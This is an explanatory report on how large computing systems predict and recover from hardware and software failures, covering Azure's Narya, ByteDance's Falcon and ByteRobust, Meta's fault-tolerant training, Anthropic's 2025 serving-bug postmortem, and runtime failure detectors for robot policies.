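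Narya, Azure's system for predicting and responding to hardware failures, had a precision of 79.5% and a recall of 50.7%. The learned model's median lead time was 2.44 days, which let Azure complete an average of 5.57 live migrations per server predicted to fail, compared with 3 when the lead time was short. In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions from the hardware failures it targeted by about 26% compared with Azure's earlier fixed response to predicted failures. The 26% therefore measures the benefit of choosing better actions, not of prediction as a whole.

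Azure has since built Narya's methods into a larger system, which became operational in 2024 and also covers AI workloads. The system mainly predicts failures of solid-state drives and other key hardware. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues report in *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* that it cut reboots by at least a further 36%. Their post is a company announcement with no figures for precision or recall, so it is weaker evidence than the Narya paper.

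The newest results for GPUs come from ByteDance. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Falcon, a predictor with a separate model for each type of fault. Falcon compares a GPU with its own recent past and with up to seven others running the same task on the same server. Each model estimates the risk of a fault in the next six hours. To filter out brief spikes, Falcon raises an alert only if several recent estimates pass a threshold, and then suppresses repeat alerts for a while. Sun and colleagues used data from 313 GPUs, training Falcon on the earlier data and testing it on the later data.

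| Type of fault | Precision | Recall | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature | 63% | 80% | 23 hours |
| Failure to replace defective memory rows | 61% | 42% | 22 hours |
| Too many uncorrected memory errors | 67% | 33% | 17 hours |
| Unknown power error | 22% | 70% | 36 hours |

These are the most detailed figures available for individual GPU faults, but the samples were small. The published rates imply that only six GPUs in the test had too many uncorrected memory errors, and that Falcon caught two of them and raised one false alarm. Sun and colleagues chose these four faults partly because they had plausible precursors. The results therefore don't extend to abrupt disconnections or to software faults, which made up 46% of the cluster's maintenance tickets.

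Falcon seems better at identifying which GPUs are deteriorating than at estimating when they will fail. An alert counts as correct if the fault follows within 48 hours, so alerts scattered evenly over that window would have a median lead time of 24 hours. Falcon's medians are not far from that. Its alerts are good enough for scheduling a replacement, but not for timing a checkpoint.

ByteDance then ran Falcon for a month on more than 10,000 GPUs, predicting only one kind of failure, in which a GPU can't replace a defective memory row. Each false alarm meant moving work, running stress tests and inspecting a machine, so the engineers set the alert threshold high to keep false alarms rare. Falcon raised 50 alerts, and engineers confirmed 40 of them. It ran every 20 minutes, so if each run covered every GPU, it produced over 21 million scores that month, with fewer than one false alarm per two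 million. But ByteDance keeps the total number of these failures confidential, so the share of them that Falcon predicted is unknown.

### How acting on a warning hides whether it was right

When Falcon raises an alert, ByteDance moves the work elsewhere and tests the machine. If that machine never fails in service, operators can't tell whether the move and the repair prevented a failure or the machine was never going to fail. Acting on a warning removes the evidence that would show whether it was right, so operators who act on warnings more consistently can learn less about the predictor's accuracy.

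Diagnosing the hardware afterward recovers part of the evidence. Engineers found a fault behind each of Falcon's 40 confirmed alerts, and Narya's precision also counts servers that Azure emptied in time and later found to be faulty. But a confirmed fault doesn't prove that a failure was averted, because a GPU with defective memory might have run for another year. Testing can also miss real faults, especially intermittent ones, and it can't show whether another action would have worked better, which was Microsoft's main problem with its old fixed policy.

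Azure dealt with this by randomising its responses. When Narya flagged a server, it chose one of several actions at random, and some experiments included a group of servers for which it did nothing. Suppose Azure receives warnings about 1,000 servers and does nothing for 100 of them, chosen at random, and 60 of those fail. Because the choice was random, about 60% of the other 900 would also have failed without help, give or take ten percentage points. If only 20% of those 900 fail, the action prevents about 40 failures per 100 warnings. If Azure always acted, it could not estimate the 60% failure rate or the 40 prevented failures, however much data it collected.

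Three rules keep the comparison fair. A server that Narya flags again stays in the same group, since its condition may still reflect the earlier action. In every group, Azure counts interruptions from the moment of the decision, so that those occurring before a slow action begins are included in its results. It also counts interruptions on the servers that receive the migrated virtual machines.

In one experiment, Microsoft expected live migration to help a great deal because it had found that 85% of servers with a certain disk-controller error failed within a week. At first, migration made no significant difference, because most of these servers failed too quickly or had disks in too poor a state for it to work. After several months, there was a clear benefit of about 28% fewer interruptions, mainly because short-lived virtual machines had time to finish and Azure placed no new ones on the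 failing servers. In another experiment, Azure stopped giving suspect servers new work for a period, then returned them to service instead of sending them for repair. Interruptions from that type of failure fell by half once Azure adopted this policy.

When Azure withholds action, some customers lose service that it could have protected. The experiments that reached a clear answer took between 12 and 140 days, while Azure kept assigning servers to the worse action. Narya's developers therefore added a bandit algorithm, which chooses each action with a probability equal to the chance, given the evidence so far, that it is the best one, so poor actions become rare but don't disappear. They found that reserving 5% to 10% of decisions for exploration worked best, because the best action can change. For one type of input/output timeout, doing nothing looked slightly better until late March 2020,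 when migration became consistently better for reasons the developers could not identify.

Narya also records the probability of each choice, so analysts can estimate how a different policy would have performed. If Narya left a server alone with a probability of 10%, its outcome counts ten times in the estimate, because it also represents nine similar servers that received some other action. Levy and colleagues used this method to estimate that replacing the fixed experiments with the bandit would have reduced interruptions by 14.4% over two months. In more recent work at Microsoft, *Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses causal inference to recommend an action for each unhealthy server.

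Randomisation is much harder for a large training job. A cloud server's failure affects perhaps one or two dozen virtual machines, while one failed GPU can stop thousands of others. Falcon also raised only 50 alerts in a month. Ignoring a random tenth of them would give five cases a month, so collecting 100 would take 20 months, and ByteDance would have retrained the model many times by then. For training clusters, the best evidence available is probably stress tests on machines that have already left the job, even though these tests can show only that a machine has a fault, not that it would have failed.

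## How do large training runs recover from faults?

Predictors so far cover only a few types of hardware fault, so most failures still interrupt a training job without useful warning. The usual historical baseline is Meta's training of the language model Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the job stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta planned 47 of these interruptions, for example to update firmware. The other 419 were unexpected and came every 3.1 hours on average. By the paper's counts, GPU problems caused 268 of the unexpected interruptions, or 64%, including 148 from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory. (The text gives 58.7%, which doesn't match the counts.) Even so, the job spent over 90% of its time on productive training and needed significant manual intervention only three times.

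### Why one GPU stops the whole job

A model this large doesn't fit on one GPU, so engineers divide the work in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic of each layer among a few GPUs. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different GPUs, each of which passes its results to the next. Data parallelism copies this whole arrangement many times, and each copy, called a replica, trains on different data. At the end of every step, the replicas add up their gradients so that they all make the same update to the model.

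If one GPU stops, the others in its pipeline wait for its results. That replica of the model can't finish computing its gradients, and every other replica waits for them. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that the communication software usually sets its list of participants at the start, so the job can't simply continue without the missing GPU. In most systems, every GPU has to reload the last checkpoint and reconnect to the others.

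A larger training job fails more often and leaves more GPUs idle each time. If each machine fails once every 1,000 days on average, a job fails about once a day on 1,000 machines and about ten times a day on 10,000.

Salpekar and colleagues report an ETTR (the share of elapsed time spent on productive training) of 95% to 97% for a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. ETTR figures from different papers are only roughly comparable, because they don't all count the same losses. Kim and colleagues, for example, include the slowdown from saving checkpoints. ETTR also doesn't measure training speed while a job is running, so one slow machine could delay thousands of GPUs without lowering the ratio.

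### ByteRobust's sequence of responses

ByteDance's recovery system, ByteRobust, can easily handle an unavailable GPU because monitoring identifies the machine to replace. Wan and colleagues also recorded many incidents in which monitoring did not identify a machine to replace. Their figures cover 778,135 training jobs over three months in 2025 or earlier.

| Type of incident | Symptom | Incidents | Share |
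|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure | Error in CUDA, the software that runs programs on GPUs | 19,968 | 36.1% |
| Explicit failure | Main processor overloaded or out of memory | 11,662 | 21.1% |
| Explicit failure | Disk or file storage problem | 5,082 | 9.2% |
| Explicit failure | Network error | 1,599 | 2.9% |
| Explicit failure | Other | 1,376 | 2.5% |
| Implicit failure | Job hangs | 5,506 | 9.9% |
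| Implicit failure | Job slows down | 442 | 0.8% |
| Implicit failure | NaN values | 148 | 0.3% |
| Manual restart | Engineers change the code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |

An explicit failure produces a clear error message or exit code, while an implicit failure doesn't. NaN means "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero.

Engineers may not be able to tell from even a clear symptom whether to replace a machine or change the code. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, the engineers' code caused 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses, and the infrastructure caused the other 21. The infrastructure caused 21 of 26 hangs, and the code caused the other five.

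ByteRobust therefore tries a series of responses:

1. **Real-time checks.** While training runs, monitoring software checks the operating system every two seconds, the GPUs every ten and the network every 30. If a check clearly identifies a broken machine, the controller evicts it (removes it from the job) and wakes a standby. For network problems it waits for several alerts, typically two within five minutes, because connections often recover on their own.
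2. **Tests while training is stopped.** If the job crashes or produces NaN values without a clear culprit, the controller stops it and runs tests suggested by the logs. After a communication error, for example, it tests the GPUs, then the connections inside each machine, then those between neighbouring machines. It evicts any machine that fails.
3. **Retry.** If every machine passes, the controller assumes that the fault was temporary and restarts the job on the same machines.
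4. **Code rollback.** If the job fails again, the controller restores an earlier version of the code. It goes straight to this step if an error message points to a particular piece of code.
5. **Replay.** If the job still fails, the controller reruns a smaller version of it on groups of machines to find the one with an unknown fault.

This order puts quick responses to common problems first. A wrong guess usually leads to one more failed restart. However, a successful restart is only weak evidence of what went wrong. ByteRobust treats the code as the cause if training resumes after a rollback, but the cause might be an intermittent hardware fault that has not reappeared yet.

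ByteRobust also updates the code when it recovers from a failure. Changes that aren't urgent wait until the next interruption, or 24 hours at most, so they rarely need their own restart. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, changing the code while keeping the same machines took 65 seconds, compared with 768 seconds for resubmitting the whole job.

### Finding a machine that computes wrongly

Replay is mainly for silent data corruption, where a machine returns wrong results without an error. At ByteDance, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool detects only 70% of these faults. Engineers there also run one training step of a small reference model on every machine, using identical input, and check that the outputs match exactly. Both tests can miss a fault that depends on particular data or communication patterns. Replay therefore keeps the original tensor and pipeline arrangement and reduces only the number of layers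 and replicas.

Wan and colleagues illustrate the method with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, of which machine 13 is faulty. ByteRobust first divides them into six groups of four consecutive machines, and each group reruns the small job. The group with machines 12 to 15 fails. ByteRobust then regroups the machines by the remainder of their number divided by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups, so ByteRobust evicts it.

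In general, with *n* groups of *m* machines, the faulty machine *x* satisfies

⌊x/m⌋ = a and x mod n = b

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of the failing groups. There is exactly one solution if *m* is no larger than *n*. Two machines in the same first-round group have numbers that differ by less than *m*, so they can't leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Repeatedly halving the suspects would take up to five rounds for 24 machines and 11 for 1,200. Replay needs two rounds in either case, as all the groups can run at once.

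The method works best with a single faulty machine, which Wan and colleagues say is typical of silent data corruption. If machines 13 and 20 were both faulty, two groups would fail in each round, and the healthy machine 14 would also be in a failing group both times. The fault must also reappear in both rounds, and one that shows up in half of replays would do so only a quarter of the time.

ByteRobust took an average of 71 minutes, and up to two hours, to resolve NaN values. Every other symptom that Wan and colleagues timed took less than two minutes on average.

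NaN values or silent data corruption also caused 37 of 678 interruptions in Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs, according to Salpekar and colleagues. They traced all 37 to seven machines, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million, and engineers found the faulty machine by working out which server held them. Meta now also trains the same model on individual servers with identical data and compares the resulting checkpoints, which should match exactly.

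Engineers discovered some of Meta's cases of corruption only when they evaluated the model. By then, recent checkpoints may be corrupted too, so engineers have to replace the machine and restart the job from a checkpoint saved before the corruption began.

*TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that silent corruption could affect training every one to two weeks at their scale. A quicker defence is to recompute the latest step whenever an update looks harmful. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd (2026) tested this by injecting faults into the matrix multiplications of models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and found that it effectively limited the damage. The method doesn't require finding the faulty machine, but it leaves that machine in the job. The largest model tested was also several hundred times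 smaller than Llama 3 405B.

### Evicting suspects without finding the cause

A hung job may produce no messages until a timeout expires, which can take 30 minutes or more. For hangs and slowdowns, ByteRobust compares the machines' stack traces, because most healthy machines should be at the same point in the program.

In one example with 16 machines, machines 0 to 11 have finished their calculations and are waiting to combine gradients. Machine 15 is stuck gathering data from other GPUs, machine 14 is trying to send results, and machines 12 and 13 are waiting to receive them. ByteRobust groups identical traces and treats the largest groups as healthy. It then looks for what the outliers have in common and finds that machines 12 to 15 form one pipeline. It evicts all four without working out which one caused the hang.

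If a job has slowed down rather than stopped, one snapshot may be misleading, so ByteRobust repeats the comparison every ten seconds for five rounds. It then evicts the parallel group it flagged most often.

Most of the machines that ByteRobust evicts are healthy. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, a pipeline spans eight machines, and usually only one or two are faulty. When a job hung during a model evaluation, ByteRobust evicted six machines and resumed training on replacements. Several days of stress tests later showed that two of the six had defective GPU cores.

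This still saves GPU time overall. Before ByteRobust, engineers at ByteDance spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing one hang by hand. A 1.5-hour delay on 9,600 GPUs wastes 14,400 GPU-hours, while testing seven healthy eight-GPU machines for three days uses about 4,000. This advantage would disappear in a small job, where one pipeline might be a large share of the machines.

Evicting whole groups affects where the job can keep its checkpoints. ByteRobust stores them in the machines' own memory and on local disks, with a backup on another machine, because loading them from remote storage is slow. Evicting a pipeline that held both a checkpoint and its backup would remove both, so ByteRobust puts each GPU's backup on a machine outside all of that GPU's parallel groups. In an example with 16 GPUs, GPUs 8 and 9 swap backups with GPUs 2 and 3.

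Saving this way is fast enough to do after every training step. On 16,384 GPUs, each save interrupted training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 12.98 seconds for a standard method, and lowered training speed by less than 1%. This nearly removes the tradeoff in the checkpoint interval formula between time spent saving and work lost in a failure, since a restart normally repeats little more than one step.

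Recovery also requires enough spare machines. ByteDance uses past daily failure rates to estimate how many machines will fail at the same time, assuming that they fail independently, and keeps enough standbys to cover 99% of cases. A job on 1,024 machines needed four standbys. In simulated evictions, the standbys made restarts up to 10.87 times faster on average than resubmitting the job.

However, this estimate counts only the machines that fail, not the healthy ones evicted with them. Evicting a pipeline of eight machines would use up all four standbys, and the job would have to wait while ByteRobust prepared four more. A cluster that evicts whole groups probably needs at least enough spares to replace one group.

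### ByteRobust's results

ByteDance used ByteRobust to train a model with more than 70 billion parameters on 9,600 GPUs for three months, and reached an effective training time ratio (ETTR) of up to 97%. The ratio was somewhat lower in a one-month job for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to the custom optimisations such models need, which led to more rollbacks and manual restarts.

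At an ETTR of 97%, ByteDance's job lost about 65 hours in three months. The paper lists 175 resolved incidents for that job, so if the list is complete, the average loss was about 22 minutes per incident. Llama 3 lost at most 130 hours to 466 interruptions, or an average of at most 17 minutes each. ByteDance's higher ETTR than Meta's therefore seems to come from fewer interruptions rather than faster recovery.

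Wan and colleagues also report how ByteRobust resolved failures across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs. Eviction after a real-time check resolved 32.52%, retries 22.70%, code rollbacks 9.20% and replay 1.23%. They don't break down the other 34.35%. Eviction after stopped tests or stack-trace comparisons presumably resolved some of these failures, but others may have needed a person.

The number of failures is also missing. The smallest total that produces all four percentages is 163, which would mean 53 evictions, 37 retries, 15 rollbacks and only two replays. If that is the total, there is very little production evidence on how reliably replay identifies the right machine.

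A separate breakdown covers the two jobs described above:

| How ByteRobust resolved the incident | Three-month job | One-month job |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction and restart | 128 (73.1%) | 71 (56.8%) |
| Code or data update requested by engineers | 20 (11.4%) | 31 (24.8%) |
| Eviction of a group based on stack traces | 15 (8.6%) | 9 (7.2%) |
| Code rollback | 12 (6.9%) | 14 (11.2%) |

These figures include only resolved incidents from two ByteDance jobs, so they can't fill the gap. They do show that evicting whole groups was fairly common, with 24 cases across both jobs.

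### Restarting without a diagnosis

ByteRobust normally tests the machines before it retries, but on the 504-GPU cluster that Lablup studied in 2025, automatic recovery was little more than retrying. Four of 12 chains of retries got training running again. The chains contained 73 attempts, including 61 retries.

Lablup compares this 33.3% success rate with 12.5% for manually started sessions, of which 13 of 104 reached training. But a chain counts as successful if any of its retries works, while each manual session gets only one attempt. If each successful chain stopped once training resumed, four of the 61 retries succeeded, or 6.6%, about half the manual rate.

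The sample is too small to show that automatic retries are worse. A single chain accounted for 30 of the failures, and with four successes in 12 chains, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 10% to 65%.

The median downtimes given earlier, 1.9 hours for automatic recovery and 3.3 hours for manual, have the same problem. Two of the four automatic recoveries took 3.25 and 9.65 hours, so the other two must have taken about half an hour or less to give a median of 1.9. One more slow automatic recovery would have raised that median considerably.

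There is better evidence that automatic retries are predictable. They usually began 10 to 11 minutes after the previous session ended, mostly because Lablup had set a ten-minute delay. Manual restarts began after a median of only two minutes, but sometimes took more than seven hours to begin when nobody was available.

In most of the failed chains, restarting did not fix the underlying problem, such as a communication error between GPUs. The failed chains used about 35 hours, or 2.7% of total training time. Lablup suggests doubling the restart delay after each failure, from 10 to 20 to 40 minutes, and choosing the response based on the GPU's error code.

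A shortage of servers caused other delays. The scheduler would not start the job with fewer than 60 of the cluster's 63 servers. After one hardware replacement, the new hardware couldn't join the cluster because nobody had renewed the GPU licences, and retries failed for hours.

In practice, the cluster had even less spare capacity than a count of three servers implies. Over 224 training sessions, gpu074, gpu119 and gpu086 accounted for more than half of all exclusions from the job. Operators often excluded them deliberately, by giving them small jobs, because they suspected the servers were slow. The spares were therefore often the servers that operators trusted least, whereas ByteDance's standbys pass health checks before they join a job.

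### Recovering on the same hardware

Many failures stop a training process but leave its GPU usable, so restarting the process can fix them. ByteRobust's retries resolved 22.7% of failures, and Kim and colleagues cite a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the processes could resolve 73%. An ordinary restart is slow because the model's state is lost when the process stops. The new process has to load a checkpoint, repeat the work done since it was saved, and reconnect to the other GPUs.

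Kim and colleagues' system, Leto, keeps the current state of the model in GPU memory owned by a separate program, the state manager, which keeps running when the training process fails. A second process on the same machine, the shadow trainer, sets up its connections to the GPUs and the other machines in advance. After a failure, the shadow trainer attaches to the preserved state and continues training.

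In case a memory fault destroys part of the model's state, Leto divides the state into blocks of 1,024 memory pages and stores 16 pages of redundant data for each block in the machine's main memory. It can use the redundant pages to reconstruct any 16 lost pages in the block.

A failure can also interrupt an update halfway, leaving some parameters with new values and others with old ones. Leto updates the model in small chunks and keeps the old version of each chunk until the new one is complete. After a failure, the shadow can restore the interrupted chunk and finish the update. This method made training steps 0.6% slower, compared with 7.1% for copying the whole state before every update.

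The shadow also takes up GPU memory, 2.2 GiB in one test. If training needs that memory, Leto replaces the shadow with one with less prepared in advance. Recovery then took up to 52 seconds in that test, instead of 26 or 27.

Kim and colleagues trained a model for 100 steps to check that recovery was exact. Every ten steps, they interrupted an update and removed 16 pages from each block. The training loss still matched that of a run without faults.

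In tests on clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs, with a failure triggered every ten minutes, Leto recovered in 6 to 19 seconds, 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best alternative for each model. The 88-second recovery mentioned earlier came from an existing method that uses standby machines and in-memory checkpoints, tested on 64 GPUs. In the same test, Leto took 19 seconds, spending only about five of them on repeated work, and raised ETTR from 80.5% to 91.0%.

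These tests favour Leto. Every failure in the main test left the hardware usable. Kim and colleagues caused the failures by killing a process, which their monitor detected within a second, while a real hang can go undetected for minutes. The test schedule also specified whether the hardware was usable, so the results don't include mistakes in diagnosis.

The benefit also depends on how often failures occur. Suppose 22.7% of failures are recoverable in place and Leto saves 69 seconds on each of those. At Llama 3's rate of one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours, it would save about 0.14% of the job's time, less than the 0.6% slowdown. Leto would break even at roughly one failure every 44 minutes, ignoring any savings from less frequent checkpoints.

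Larger jobs may well fail that often. Kim and colleagues simulated a job on 131,072 GPUs with a failure every ten minutes. When half the failures left the hardware usable, Leto raised ETTR by about four percentage points. When none did, ETTR fell by 0.3 points. No one has yet measured Leto on real failures in a large cluster.

### Letting the healthy GPUs continue

Leto shortens the interruption, but the whole job still stops. FT-HSDP, a system by Salpekar and colleagues, keeps most of the job running by dividing it into replicas that can fail separately. A test on about 98,000 GPUs used 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. If one GPU fails, its replica goes offline for repair, and the other 11 continue after a short pause.

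The repaired replica has to catch up while the others keep training. During their next step, it copies a healthy replica's state from the end of the previous step, and it contributes zero when the replicas add up their gradients. It then applies the same total to the same starting state as the others, so its copy of the model matches theirs and it does not have to do the work it missed.

Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Restarting the whole job takes about ten minutes, which leaves eight minutes for training and gives an effective training time ratio of 44%. With FT-HSDP, a fault-tolerant training method, they measured that training stopped completely for about three minutes when one replica failed. In each 18-minute interval, the job would then run at full capacity for eight minutes and at 11/12 of capacity for seven, which would raise the ratio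 to 80%.

Both figures are estimates from very few experiments, because tests at this scale are expensive. The 44% leaves out the work that has to be repeated from the last checkpoint, so a full restart would do even worse.

The failure rate matters even more. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs, with eight per server, would fail about every 50 minutes. A full restart would then give an ETTR of 80%, and FT-HSDP about 93%. Letting the healthy replicas continue would still be worthwhile, but the advantage would shrink from 36 percentage points to 13.

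Continuing with fewer replicas also changes training, since each step uses less data. Salpekar and colleagues tested the effect on 256 GPUs, using models with 3 billion active parameters. Training fluctuated more, but they found no noticeable difference in the final results, even with three replicas offline at the same time for 4,000 steps. They acknowledge that this may not hold at full scale, where training the same model twice for comparison is too expensive for almost everyone.

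## What do deployed models, robots and vehicles do when they are about to fail?

A deployed model can give bad outputs while every machine that runs it is working normally. One cause is drift, a change in the model's inputs. For example, a model trained to read invoices will make more mistakes if a large supplier adopts a new layout. Engineers call an input unlike the training data out-of-distribution. A faulty update can also introduce mistakes that the previous version didn't make. A bug in the serving software, which passes requests to the model and turns its calculations into answers, can make those answers worse even when the model itself is fine.

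None of these has to produce an error message or a slow response, so the usual health checks still pass.

### How three bugs degraded Claude in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three bugs in how the company served its Claude language models. The bugs overlapped that August and September and lowered the quality of the models' responses.

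| Bug | Effect | Models | Began | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing | Short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | New routing logic from 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers | Stray characters, such as Thai in an English answer, or obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

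The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had much worse service than others.

An attempted repair exposed the compiler bug. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and uses these probabilities to pick one at random. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, which could make the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next.

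Anthropic tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released them to small groups of users first. These checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them to the load-balancing change.

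A benchmark would probably have missed the routing bug in its early weeks because the drop in the average score would have been too small. Suppose the right servers answer 80% of test questions correctly and the wrong ones only 40%. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average score by 0.32 percentage points, while the standard error of a 1,000-question test is about 1.3 points. The test would need over 60,000 questions for the drop to be twice the standard error. At 16% misrouting, the score would fall by 6.4 points, which 1,000 questions would easily reveal, but only if the test ran on the live system that week. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously in production, and it has added tests for unexpected characters.

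Users noticed the problem and engineers diagnosed it. The first fix for the routing bug came 30 days after the bug appeared. Anthropic's status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), reports mitigations for all three causes by 12 September.

### Rolling back, switching models and abstaining

Rollback ended two of the three bugs, and an automatic system could have rolled back sooner if it had identified the right changes to reverse. But reversing the latest change when complaints rose on 29 August would only have returned misrouting to about its earlier level, because the fault dated from 5 August. An automatic rollback that stops as soon as complaints fall could therefore leave the original fault in place. Rollback also doesn't help when inputs change, because the older model wasn't trained on the new invoice layout either.

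Switching to another model works only if the second model doesn't share the fault. The compiler bug was in software that several Claude models used on Google's TPU chips, so moving requests from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 3 might not have helped. Moving them to the same model on another company's cloud would have avoided both bugs that began in late August. For this kind of fault, a fallback that uses different serving software seems more useful than one that uses a different model.

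A model can also abstain, either by giving no answer or by passing the case to a person or a simpler system. This makes sense when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. *SelfHeal* (Shamszaman, Sardar and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this on a model that recommends medical treatments. Simple rules blocked any drug that conflicted with a patient's allergies, which cut unsafe recommendations from 14.8% to zero. When the system also searched for a safe alternative, its accuracy was 95.1%, compared with 95.96% for the original model. However, the researchers had inserted the allergy conflicts themselves, and rules like these block only the dangers that someone has written a rule for.

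### Retraining without learning from mistakes

Retraining is the usual remedy for changed inputs because it can teach the model the new layout. It is slower than the other responses, and it is riskier to automate because the new training data may contain the failures that retraining is meant to correct. If a company trained its next model on answers logged during a serving bug, the model could learn to reproduce them. Fixing the serving software would then no longer remove the fault, because it would be in the model's weights.

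A model's own outputs are poor training data even when nothing is broken. If the invoice model misreads 5% of totals in the new layout and then trains on its own readings, those errors are labeled as correct in the training data. Rare content can also disappear. Suppose one in 1,000 of a language model's texts mentions a certain disease, and its successor trains only on 1,000 of those texts. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, neither the successor nor later models trained on its output would have any examples of it to train on.

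A held-out gate reduces this risk. Engineers set aside examples that no version of the model trains on, with labels from people or later outcomes rather than from the model itself. A retrained model replaces the current one only if it does at least as well on these examples. For the invoice model, the set should include both old and new layouts, to show whether retraining helped with new invoices and whether it made the model worse on old ones.

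The gate also becomes weaker with repeated use. If a candidate that is no better than the current model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such candidates passes. A system that retrains automatically every night would produce 20 candidates in three weeks, so it needs fresh test examples and should keep the old model ready for a rollback. Like Anthropic's benchmarks, the gate can't detect a fault that affects very few requests unless the test set is very large.

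### Signals that a model is about to fail

Anthropic had weeks to diagnose its bugs, but a robot about to drop something may have seconds, so it needs a signal that a monitor can calculate while the robot is working. The main candidates are a shift in the inputs, the model's uncertainty, and disagreement between several of its outputs or between several models.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors of all these kinds on five robot tasks. In robotics, a policy is the trained model that turns camera images and other readings into movements. The policies tested learned from human demonstrations and planned a short sequence of movements at a time. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged. Flagging runs at random would score 50%.

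| Signal | How the detector measures it | Balanced accuracy | Average time of a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in inputs | How unfamiliar the camera images are | 67% | 18% of the way through |
| Uncertainty | How widely the possible plans vary | 74% | 25% |
| Disagreement | How much the plan changes from one moment to the next | 68% | 42% |

A shift in inputs shows that a situation is new, but not whether the robot can handle it. Another input detector in the study, which measured distance from familiar images, falsely flagged 76% of successful runs. Input monitoring would have missed the Claude bugs because they affected ordinary requests.

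Uncertainty is difficult to measure when several options are good. If half of a robot's sampled plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the plans differ greatly even though all of them would work. Römer and colleagues therefore use entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few clear groups. Ten plans split evenly between left and right have an entropy of ln 2 (0.69), while ten plans that are all different have an entropy of ln 10 (2.30). However, no measure of uncertainty can reveal a mistake that the policy makes confidently.

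Disagreement has a similar weakness. The detector compares the overlapping parts of two consecutive plans. It tends to give a false alarm when the robot settles on going left or right, and it misses a robot that does the wrong thing consistently. Comparing separate models also misses consistent mistakes if the models learned them from the same data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that adds a model that interprets images to check whether the robot is making progress. This catches consistent mistakes, but only as they happen.

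### How a robot's alarm threshold is set

FIPER, a failure predictor from Römer and colleagues, combines an input signal with an uncertainty signal. It needs no examples of failures, which are dangerous to collect and too varied to list in advance.

1. Two neural networks process each camera image, after the policy has reduced it to a compact summary. The first has random, fixed weights, and the second has learned to imitate it on successful runs. Their outputs are close for familiar images and differ for unfamiliar ones, so the difference measures novelty.
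2. The policy generates a batch of possible plans, and FIPER calculates their entropy.
3. FIPER adds up each score over the last few moments, so that one odd image doesn't cause an alarm.
4. It raises an alarm only if both totals pass their thresholds.

The thresholds come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past successful runs to limit false alarms. Suppose engineers record ten successful runs and set the threshold at the highest score in any of them. If the next successful run is under the same conditions, each of the 11 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 1 in 11, or about 9%. With 50 recorded runs, the same rule would reduce this to about 2%. Taking the highest score from each of the 50 runs and setting the threshold at the fifth highest of those would give about 10% but detect more failures. *Uncertainty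 Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets its thresholds similarly, at the 90% quantile of the runs' highest scores.

This guarantee limits false alarms but sets no minimum on how many failures the robot will catch. It also applies only while conditions stay the same, but a failure predictor matters most when they change.

The five tasks were sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object into position, folding a rope into a pretzel shape, and pushing a chair. The rope and chair tasks used real robots. To cause failures, the experiments varied conditions such as the size of the blocks, how the rope lay at the start, or the chair's starting position. FIPER calibrated its thresholds on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one.

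| Type of threshold | Failures flagged | Successful runs falsely flagged | Average time of a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set separately for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% of the way through |
| Band covering the whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| One constant value | 59% | 13% | 45% |

Setting a separate threshold for each moment gave the best overall score, but the conformal guarantee doesn't cover this method because it limits false alarms at any one moment, not over a whole run. Even the band had more false alarms than the 1% to 10% it was set to allow, probably because many of the successful test runs took place under changed conditions.

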